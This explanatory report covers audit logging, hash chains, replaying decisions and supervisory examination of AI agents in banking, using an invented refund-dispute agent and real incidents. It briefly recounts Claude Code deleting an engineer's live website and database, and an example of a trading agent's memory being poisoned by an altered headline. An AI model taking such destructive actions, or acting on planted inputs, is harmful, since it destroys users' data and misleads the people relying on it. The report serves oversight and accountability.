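Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in use. For credit scoring, the duty starts in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

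The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The example lender has no such list for its credit model, so it must work out which events serve the three purposes.

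Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*, which reproduces the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

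A lender that deleted its logs after six months would lose the record of most loans before learning whether they went bad. The requirement that the retention period be "appropriate to the intended purpose" should rule this out, though a firm could argue about how much longer it must keep the logs. The duty covers only logs under a firm's control, which matters more for bought systems. If the vendor holds all the logs, the deployer has none to keep, so it needs a contractual right to a copy. None of these duties is likely to apply to the dispute agent, which is probably not high-risk.

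### The logging standard and the example of algorithmic trading

A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually supply some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), suggests that an entry contain a timestamp, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and the event's severity. Events in normal operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention can all trigger an entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that logs must record the retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery that follow an error. Firms must explain how they choose which events to log and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory.

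The standard was still unfinished in the latest dated report, *Two standards, one architecture*, where Smith (2026) wrote on 5 June that it had just reached the final draft stage. The German standards body DIN lists it as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was published for comment in May. It refers to the standard and ties logging to the Act's requirements. Once the EU formally recognises the companion, firms that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

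Both drafts leave much to the firm's own assessment of risk. The ISO/IEC draft's introduction gives a good reason for this: developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. This discretion also means that two lenders could follow the standard and keep very different records.

The ISO/IEC draft sets only a general standard, that timestamps should be accurate enough for the type of event. The EU's MiFID II rules on securities trading, which took effect in January 2018, set exact limits. Firms using high-frequency trading algorithms had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of coordinated universal time and record events to the microsecond. The tolerance was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trades agreed by voice. Firms also had to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision and keep records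 of orders for five years.

Traders needed a common clock because investigators have to combine logs from many firms. If two firms' clocks differ by a second, investigators can't tell which firm's order came first when the orders arrived less than a second apart. A dispute agent doesn't need timestamps accurate to the microsecond, since a language model takes seconds to answer. But a common clock, an identifier for the algorithm and a fixed storage period for records would be useful for agents, and securities supervisors have shown that firms can provide them.

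### Hash chains and what they leave unproved

A log is weak evidence if the firm can quietly edit it after a complaint. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers both the latest record and the previous hash:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), record(t))

Here H is the hash function, record(t) is the entry at step t and h(t) is its hash. Suppose the log holds three records, with hashes that begin a91c, 70fe and 3b5d. An employee changes the second record from "refund refused" to "refund offered, customer declined", so its hash now begins c248. The third hash was computed from 70fe, so it no longer matches. Anyone who recomputes the chain can see that something changed at the second record.

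The employee could also recompute every later hash, which takes a computer moments, so the chain protects the log only if someone else holds a recent hash that the employee can't alter. The lender could send its latest hash to its auditor every evening. This commits the lender to every record so far without revealing any of them. Records written after that can still be changed undetected until the lender sends the next hash.

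Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a fuller version of this design that groups events into batches and publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. Publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so the lender would pay $4.60 a month if each of its 20,000 monthly disputes produced ten events. A supervised bank probably doesn't need a blockchain, because its auditor or supervisor could hold the hashes. The researchers acknowledge that a public chain is useful mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party to do this.

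A record can still be false despite these safeguards. If the agent logs "no receipt in file" when the receipt is there, the chain will preserve the error. An intruder who takes over the computer can also write false entries from then on, and they will fit the chain as well as true ones do.

A hash chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes this from its goals, because an action that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the hashes. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This can be true for entries that reached the log, but not for a refund paid by a route that bypassed it.

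An examiner can test for missing records by comparing the agent's log with records that someone else keeps. If the card network processed 9,214 refunds from the lender in October, and the agent's log and the staff's records together account for only 9,180, 34 refunds need an explanation. Refusals are harder to check this way because no money moves, but the lender can compare the number of complaints it received with the number of traces.

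### Observability instead of an opened black box

*How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Hsu's article in the newsletter Open Banker, proposes that supervisors could ask firms for good traces of generative AI and stop asking them to explain the model's internal workings. Hsu enforced the older expectations as Acting Comptroller of the OCC from May 2021 to February 2025.

Hsu thinks interpretability creates trust because it lets people repair a model. When a bank's valuation model fails, for example, staff can trace the failure to a wrong trading position or a badly set parameter and fix it. Nobody can yet interpret a large language model well enough to know how to fix it. But banks put language models inside larger systems, with document searches, filters and other tools, and can often find and fix a fault there. Regulators should therefore ask for observability, which means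 seeing enough of the system to diagnose and correct a failure.

Hsu recommends reading the model's written reasoning, tracing agents' steps, and dividing a task into a fixed series of small prompts. For example, Hsu divides a money-laundering investigation into ten prompts. One summarises the transaction, another checks it against a list of warning signs, and another drafts the report. Compliance staff write the prompts and can check each result, so they can find and revise a prompt that went wrong.

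The example lender could break down a dispute in the same way. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund, and the trace shows that the transaction lookup returned an error, which the agent treated as "no such payment". The lender can make the agent stop on errors without understanding how the language model works. In another case, the trace might show that the agent had the right receipt and terms but then wrote that the customer had sent nothing. This would locate the fault in the model without explaining it. The lender could still add a step that lists the attachments, then test whether the mistake becomes rarer.

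Hsu admits that written reasoning can be unfaithful, that fixed prompts can be brittle at scale and open to malicious instructions hidden in the input, and that traces can be incomplete. Incomplete traces matter most here because the proposal depends on seeing enough. Observability also helps explain failures that somebody has already noticed, but it may not expose the others. If the agent is slightly less generous to customers who write poor English, every trace may look reasonable, and only a comparison across thousands of disputes will reveal the pattern. When nobody can undo an action, diagnosing the failure afterwards is also a poor substitute for preventing it.

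The proposal still seems right for the dispute agent, provided that supervisors ask for more than the debugging tools firms already use. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that those tools are built on the assumption that one honest party both writes and reads the logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, or who can retract it. An examiner needs that information to decide whether the firm broke a rule, even though engineers can fix a bug without it. US bank supervisors have neither accepted nor rejected the idea, because the 2026 US guidance leaves out generative AI.

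### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storing the text is cheap. If a dispute's trace takes up half a megabyte, the lender's agent will produce 10 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes in five years, which fits on an ordinary disk. Photographs of receipts would increase this several times. Logging also doesn't need to slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the firm's rules and writes a signed record. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

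Searching a log can be harder than keeping it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of structured records with plain text searches. Only 1.3% of the text search results were relevant for questions about which safety rule had applied to an action, and 7.7% were relevant for questions about which agent had delegated a task. All the structured search results were relevant. A firm that keeps its records only as unstructured text may have the evidence but be unable to produce it in time.

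Privacy is a harder problem, because card complaints can reveal a lot about people's lives, such as an illness in a dispute over a clinic's bill. EU data protection law requires firms to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary, which conflicts with a plan to record everything for years. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also warns that detailed logs can be used to monitor employees. It recommends limiting what the logs are used for, who can access them and how long they are kept, with a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires.

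The lender can put a document's hash in the chain and store the document separately, then delete the document when the law requires without breaking the chain. After that, nobody can learn from the log what the document contained. But anyone can guess a short or predictable entry by hashing every possibility, such as every refund from $1 to $500, and seeing which result matches. To prevent this, the lender has to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

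For documents it still holds, the lender can encrypt each event with a separate key. An auditor who wants three events out of a thousand then receives three keys and cannot read the other 997. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, in their version, a court that compels the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch can read everything in the batch.

Trade secrets limit what the lender can record, because the vendor may not disclose its model's full reasoning or changes to its own filters. The lender can still log everything it sent, everything it got back and the version name the vendor supplied. For information the vendor withholds, The Regulatory Review suggests controlled access, redaction or structured summaries, as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. For example, a vendor might show its own logs to the supervisor under a duty of confidentiality and give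 the lender only the reference numbers.

### When several firms' agents are involved

Suppose the dispute agent asks a hotel's agent whether a customer cancelled in time, and the hotel's agent asks a booking company's agent. The answer comes back "no", and the lender refuses the refund. The lender's log contains the question and the answer, but not the booking record the answer depended on. Nian and colleagues consider such partial traces normal when several firms are involved, and note that details of where a statement came from often disappear when someone copies it into an email or a report.

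Each firm could record enough to join the logs later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation it presented, the time, the outcome, and a job identifier that each agent passes to the next. Bindschaedler and colleagues add the hash of the log entry containing the first agent's request. The hotel's log would then point to a single entry in the lender's log, and if either firm later substituted a different question, the other could show it.

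Someone still has to make sure that the agents' records fit together. The Singapore Consensus assigns this to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks to the agents. That works inside one firm, but there may be no such layer between a bank and a hotel, and the bank's supervisor may have no power to demand the hotel's records. Publishing hashes doesn't solve this, because a hash can confirm a record that the hotel hands over but can't make the hotel keep it. Before connecting its agent to the hotel's, the bank would do better to agree with the hotel on what each will record, how long each will keep it and who may ask to see it.

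## Reconstructing a decision or an incident

In November 2026 the example lender's agent refused a $420 refund to a customer who had cancelled a hotel booking in time. The hotel later confirmed the cancellation, and the lender paid. The lender still needs to know why the agent refused, since it may be making the same mistake with other customers. It can find out by reconstruction, which means rebuilding what a system did in a particular case from records and reruns. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

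### From the complaint to the first rerun

The investigators should start by writing down their question, because the evidence they need depends on it. They may be able to tell from the log alone whether the agent broke the lender's refund rules. They will have to run the agent again to learn what made it refuse, and search thousands of other disputes to learn how many other customers lost money. In this case, they ask which of the agent's inputs, if any, led it to refuse.

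Investigators then need to secure the records before anyone repairs anything. A developer who immediately rewrites the agent's instructions can make the old ones hard to recover. The investigators should also collect records that the lender doesn't control, such as the hotel's copy of the cancellation email. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence about AI trading agents as an auditor would, with records from exchanges and brokers at the top and the agent's own explanation at the bottom. In the paper's fictional example, an agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

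Investigators next merge all the records into one timeline. At 14:02:10 the complaint arrives. At 14:02:13 the agent looks up the payment. At 14:02:15 its search tool returns the customer's cancellation email, the hotel's current terms, and an older version of those terms from 2024 that allowed no cancellations. At 14:02:31 the agent refuses. The order of events lets investigators rule out some explanations. For instance, if the agent had refused before the search finished, the old terms could not have caused the refusal.

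The investigators must then restore the version in use at 14:02, including the model, instructions, tools and settings. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads an altered headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys shares on days 3 and 5 because of that belief. Investigators who reran the day 5 order with an empty memory would probably get a different decision and learn nothing about the original one. If the dispute agent keeps notes on hotels, the investigators need those notes as they stood at the time.

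They can attempt a replay only after that, by running the same version again on the recorded inputs. They should connect that version to a simulated payment system, or every rerun that grants the refund will pay the customer another $420.

### Exact replay, statistical replay and records alone

The best result is an exact replay, in which the rerun reproduces the original output. The lender can expect this from its credit model, so a different score would mean that some record is missing or wrong. After an exact replay, the investigators can change one input and attribute any change in the score to it.

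The agent may answer differently each time, so the lender can only replay the case statistically, by running it many times and reporting how often each result occurs. In 100 reruns, the agent refuses the refund 83 times. Allowing for chance, its true refusal rate in these conditions is probably between 74% and 89%. The original refusal was therefore typical behaviour, which is useful to know before starting a long investigation.

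Sometimes nobody can run the system again, perhaps because the vendor has withdrawn the model. Investigators can still establish from records alone what the agent received, what it did, and whether staff followed the rules. They usually can't establish what the agent would have done under different conditions. A firm should state which of the three kinds of result it has, since a supervisor could easily mistake a confident account based on logs for a replay.

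Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, compared repeated runs of several language models on invented financial cases. When the task was to investigate data errors, Claude Sonnet 4, by now an old model, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine" for a record with a negative trade price. A reviewer who compared only the decisions would have missed that the first run had called a tool to alert a human and the other two had not.

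Even the matching decisions in that experiment need care. When the test program could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, which for this task was also "quarantine", and the logs didn't mark the defaults. The number of runs matters as well. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

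which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A vendor that reports perfect agreement over three runs has therefore shown much less than one that reports it over eight.

### What the old hotel terms explain

To find a cause, the investigators change one factor at a time. They remove the 2024 terms from the documents, leave everything else alone, and run the case another 100 times. Refusals fall from 83 to 12. The 71-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance can't account for it. In this case and with this version, including the old terms makes the agent far more likely to refuse.

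The investigators can go a little further and ask about the original refusal. Without the old terms the agent refuses in only 12 runs out of 100, so at most 12 of the 83 refusals would have happened anyway. The document therefore made the difference in at least

(0.83 − 0.12) / 0.83 ≈ 86%

of them. If the reruns reproduce the original conditions, the probability that this customer would have got the refund without the old terms is at least 86%, give or take sampling error. It isn't 100%, and no number of reruns would tell the lender for certain what would have happened on that one occasion.

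Removing a document shortens the text, moves the other documents up, and removes a contradiction between two sets of terms. The investigators can separate these effects by first replacing the document with an unrelated one of the same length, and then restoring the old terms with only the sentence about cancellations deleted. If refusals stay near 12 in both tests, that sentence is probably responsible. They should also run a test that keeps the old terms and removes the current ones, to check that the agent isn't simply responding to having fewer documents.

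Changing one factor at a time can also miss a document that influenced the decision. Suppose the lender's database held two copies of the old terms and the search returned both. Removing either copy alone might still leave 83 refusals, so neither would appear to matter. If no single item seems to have an effect, investigators should try removing related items together.

The experiment doesn't show why the model trusted terms from 2024 over newer ones in the same search results. It also covers only this dispute, though the lender can now search its traces for other refusals in which the agent received outdated terms, and rerun those. Deleting the document wouldn't fully fix the problem, because the agent would still refuse this valid claim 12% of the time. The lender can also look for causes outside the model. Somebody failed to remove the old terms when the hotel sent new ones, and the search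 tool doesn't check dates. The lender can fix both problems without knowing anything more about the model.

### Why a rerun may not match the original

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's choice of each token is. If the model gives candidate i a score zᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the better one wins 73% of the time at T = 1 and over 99% at T = 0.2. At zero, the software always takes the highest score. A lender might expect a temperature of zero to give exact replays, provided that it really used that setting. In Khatchadourian's experiments the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had left the setting out.

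Even a temperature of exactly zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer twice. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open language model, at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the company got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

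This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The lender's output therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the vendor's server. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may change. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part when a language model generates text.

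The company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version built into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. That version can also repeat answers exactly at temperatures above zero by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices. A firm that runs a language model itself can therefore make exact replay possible if it accepts slower processing, but the example lender would have to persuade its vendor to do so.

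Studies of financial tasks have found the same problem in varying degrees. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models at temperature zero, 16 times in each condition, and counted how often the text was identical. Two small models produced identical text every time. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest whose size they give, did so in 12.5% of runs. They conclude that firms should prefer small models for regulated work, but five models are too few to show that size caused the difference, and 16 identical runs don't rule out different text in 17% of future runs. Identical wording is also a stricter test than a lender needs if it only wants to know whether the customer gets the refund. A more useful finding is that outputs vary with the order in which a search tool returns documents. The lender can remove this variation with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

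The vendor may also have updated the model since the original decision, as Ren and colleagues warn. The lender could detect some updates by running the same 50 stored complaints every night and watching for a sudden change in the results.

Investigators should be cautious about using a successor in place of a model the vendor has retired, because the two may give different results. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applied models from seven developers to the same texts, for thirteen measures used in finance and accounting research, and found that the numbers depended on the choice of model. Two versions from one vendor may differ less, but the lender can check this only while both are available. It should run them side by side on a few hundred old disputes before the older one is retired.

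Finally, the outside world changes, so an agent that looks up the hotel's terms during a rerun will get today's terms. Khatchadourian distinguishes this kind of live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the investigator supplies the replies recorded at the time. A controlled replay is the right choice for finding out why the agent refused in November, but the agent may make a request that it didn't make originally, and there will be no recorded reply to supply. The investigators need to decide in advance how to treat those runs, for example by counting them separately.

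### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. It is an independent agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and does not assign blame or liability.

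Uber gave the investigators a playback of the data from the car's sensors and controls, and they used it to build a timeline. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets it out to fractions of a second:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
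| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
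| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had not failed, since the system detected the woman early enough. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions. Without that history, it treated an object as stationary or assigned it the usual path for its type, such as a bicycle travelling along its lane. The system therefore never determined that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk unless it had consistently tracked them as pedestrians.

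The last 1.2 seconds involve a separate design decision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and stopping in that distance needed

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared

When an emergency required more than the limit, the system delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the system then could not avoid a crash within the limit, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

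The investigators checked Uber's data against the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, and the speeds and movements agreed. The operator said she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to the streaming service's records. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds.

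The investigators also asked what would have happened under different conditions. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran the scene through the September 2018 version of its software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors. But separate track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supported Volvo's results. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply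 before hitting it.

These findings led the investigators to examine the company. Uber could have foreseen the danger, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cameras could catch operators using phones, but it rarely checked the video, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

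The published findings don't explain why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB did not need to know, because it judged that such errors were to be expected in an experimental system and that Uber should have had other protections in place. Uber later changed its system to keep an object's history when its classification changed, stopped suppressing the brakes, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. The investigators also stated what they couldn't determine, including whether the car had begun its planned slowing before the operator took the wheel.

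### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code is an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software. In March and April 2026, users complained for about six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. It reports that the interface other firms use to call the model directly was unaffected, and that Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April.

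On 26 March, Anthropic released one of these changes to make old sessions resume faster. It was supposed to delete the agent's earlier reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made the agent "seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes were hard to tell apart because each affected different users at different times, so people reported quite different symptoms.

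A customer who sent the same text straight to the model would not have reproduced the fault. Nor would a tester who replayed a whole session without a break, because the bug appeared only after an hour's pause. For an agent, "the version in force" therefore has to include the surrounding software, and a replay may need to reproduce the timing as well as the text. Anthropic could trace the fault because it had its own release history. A lender with a similar problem would have had the complaints but no list of changes, unless its contract required notice of them.

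The fault may also lie with the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code had erased an engineer's live website, including a database with years of course data. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the real system as a duplicate that it could safely delete.

Software is not yet a good substitute for investigators in such cases. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, on which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%. Such a tool can suggest where to look first, but investigators should rerun the case with the suspected step changed before accepting its answer.

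### Reconstructibility as a separate requirement

AEPROSER, a Spanish association of outsourcing companies, proposed in its *Response to Consultation* (2026) to the Financial Stability Board that supervisors explicitly ask for reconstruction. It defines "reconstructibility" as an institution's ability to recover the chain linking data, models, decisions, oversight and the people accountable, and wants the Board to distinguish this from explainability.

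The example lender can explain a credit refusal with SHAP, but if it has lost the record of the threshold in force that day, it can't prove that a risk of 0.12 was too high. The refusal is then explainable but not reconstructible. In the dispute agent's case, the lender can recover every step but still can't say why the model treated the old terms as correct. AEPROSER points out that a firm may be exposed even when its model worked properly, because it can't demonstrate who decided what.

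AEPROSER presents reconstructibility as a complement to explainability, not a replacement for it. As a trade association, it has an obvious reason to favor a requirement that its members can meet by keeping good records, but keeping such records is not easy. Ren and colleagues found that none of the studies of trading agents they reviewed had recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

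Supervisors could test directly whether a firm can reconstruct a decision or an incident. The Regulatory Review proposes "proof drills", in which a firm takes one recent case and assembles a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The firm has a fixed time to do this, and the suggested starting point for some kinds of work is 72 hours. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse their response to an attack because written plans often fail in practice. A firm that can't produce the file has a weakness in its controls, though it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. A named person must fix the weakness before the firm repeats the drill.

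The proposal describes drills as recurring but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An examiner would learn more by giving no warning and choosing the case, because a lender will pick a tidy one. The examiner should also sometimes ask for an old case, since a file from last week doesn't test whether the lender can still recover a model version from two years ago. A single success is weak evidence, because if the lender can't reconstruct 10% of its cases, one random drill has only a 10% chance of exposing this. Monthly random drills over a year have a 72% chance.

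The main objection to both proposals is that a sequence of events doesn't explain why a decision was made. The lender could pass every drill with a flawless file on an unfair refusal, and the file might contain no sign of the unfairness. The objection is correct, so a supervisor should not accept a complete file as evidence that the decision was sound. A list of events also doesn't meet a legal requirement to give people accurate reasons, such as the one in Regulation B for refused credit.

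The objection is weaker when the reconstruction includes reruns. When the lender removed the old terms, refusals fell from 83 to 12, so it learned something about what caused the refusals as well as the order of events. It could then correct the documents and find other customers to repay. Similarly, the NTSB learned enough to criticise Uber's design without an explanation of how the classifier worked.

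The lender has no way to predict the next failure. If it knew why the model preferred the old terms, it might foresee trouble with expired price lists or superseded contracts. Without that knowledge, it has to think of each possible failure and test for it separately. Uber was in the same position when it ran its new software on the Tempe crash. The simulation showed that the car would have braked for that woman on that road, but not which other people it might fail to recognise.

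## How examiners and outside assessors question a firm

Supervisors get a firm's test reports, logs and reconstructed cases through supervisory dialogue, a repeated exchange of requests, evidence, questions and findings with the firm. They also learn things that aren't in these records, such as whether the person named as a model's owner knows what the model does.

Suppose that the example lender is a national bank, so that the OCC supervises it, and that a team of examiners arrives in December 2026 to look at its AI. (The examination and its figures are invented.)

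### An examination from start to finish

The examiners first need to know what AI the lender uses. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The lender hands over an inventory of 14 systems. To find any systems it omits, the examiners compare it with records that other departments keep for other purposes, such as invoices from software vendors and the list of accounts that can send payments without a person logging in. In the invoices they find a fifteenth system, a tool that the collections department rents to write letters to late payers.

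The team can't examine fifteen systems closely in three weeks, so it ranks them by the harm each could do. The dispute agent comes first because it moves money 20,000 times a month, mostly without anyone checking beforehand. The credit model is second. A tool that drafts internal memos comes last, even though it runs on the firm's most advanced model.

The firm has usually ranked its own AI systems, and an examiner who accepts that ranking lets the firm decide what gets examined. US insurance regulators face this problem with a questionnaire from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer's answers should affect which procedures the regulators carry out and how thorough they are, and an insurer whose use of AI looks limited or low in risk may not have to complete the later parts. But one of those parts relies on the company's own assessments of risk and materiality.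 Regulators would do well to check a few of the systems the company ranked lowest.

The examiners then choose 60 disputes that the agent decided. Twenty are the largest refusals of the quarter, 20 are cases in which an employee overruled the agent, and 20 are random. The large refusals and the overruled cases are more likely to expose a serious mistake. Only the random cases can show how often mistakes happen, and 20 are too few to show much. If the agent got all 20 right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would still be

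1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The examiners depend on the lender's own, larger tests for a better estimate, and the 60 cases help them judge whether to trust those tests. If the lender's staff had already reviewed one of the 60 and marked a plainly wrong refusal as correct, the rest of their marking is doubtful too.

The team should mainly request documents that already exist, such as the minutes of the meeting where the firm approved the agent, test reports, the vendor's notices of changes and the list of incidents. A firm can write a good description of its controls in the two weeks before a visit, but it can't easily produce six months of minutes recording debate about them. Some supervisors announce what they may request, as the director of Michigan's Department of Insurance and Financial Services did in a January bulletin on AI and similar technologies (Fox, 2026). This encourages firms to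 keep the records, though it also gives them time to tidy up the ones they expect to hand over.

Examiners learn most from interviews when they see people separately and ask about particular events. The head of disputes, the engineer who maintains the agent and the employee who reviews large refunds can all describe the procedure for reporting a fault, because they have all read it. But if examiners ask when someone last used it, the head of disputes may remember a case from March that the engineer has never heard of. One of them may have a poor memory, or the report may never have reached the person who could fix the fault, which examiners can check in the engineer's list of repairs.

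According to The Daily Record, examiners ask whether banks have controls such as "kill switches". To check that the switch works, the team asks an employee to stop a test copy of the agent while it works through a batch of disputes. This takes 25 minutes, because only one engineer has the password and that engineer is at lunch. If the agent works round the clock, it settles about 28 disputes an hour, so it would settle about 12 more during the delay. The lender could tolerate that, but a firm whose system traded shares could not. The team also learns that nobody has decided who will settle disputes while the agent is off.

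When the examiners write up their findings, they should describe what is wrong, the evidence for it, the harm that could follow, what has to change and by when. A finding such as "monitoring of the agent needs strengthening" is nearly useless, because the lender could respond by buying another dashboard. Some months later, the examiners need to test the remedy, preferably on a sample of disputes from after the change, and not just accept a memo confirming that the lender has introduced the new procedure.

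### A weak answer and the next question

An examiner asks the head of disputes how the lender would notice if the agent began refusing refunds it should grant. "We monitor it continuously," the head replies, "and complaints are steady at about 1% of cases." The answer is true but of little use to the examiner, because customers the agent wrongly refuses may give up without complaining.

The examiner turns to a mistake the lender already knows about. "In November the agent refused a hotel refund after reading terms from 2024. What changed on your dashboard that week?" The dashboard showed no change. "How many other customers did it refuse after reading expired terms," the examiner asks, "and how many of them complained?" The head of disputes doesn't know and offers to send a note, but the examiner asks to see the traces instead.

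The traces list every document the agent retrieved, so an engineer can search them while the examiner watches. Since September the agent has refused 64 refunds after retrieving expired hotel terms. Two experienced employees decide those disputes again without seeing the agent's answers, and they grant 41 of the refunds. Only three of those 41 customers had complained. Complaints therefore exposed about 7% of these mistakes, so the lender would probably not have noticed the problem.

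The lender agrees to repay the customers and to have staff recheck 300 randomly chosen refusals every month. The examiner could later recheck 30 of those refusals to see whether the staff caught the mistakes.

The examiner succeeded by asking about one event and then going to evidence that the head of disputes had not selected. But if the lender had paid the customer in November and recorded nothing, the examiner would not have known to ask about the hotel case. This is why examiners also read court filings, the press, and complaints that customers send directly to public authorities.

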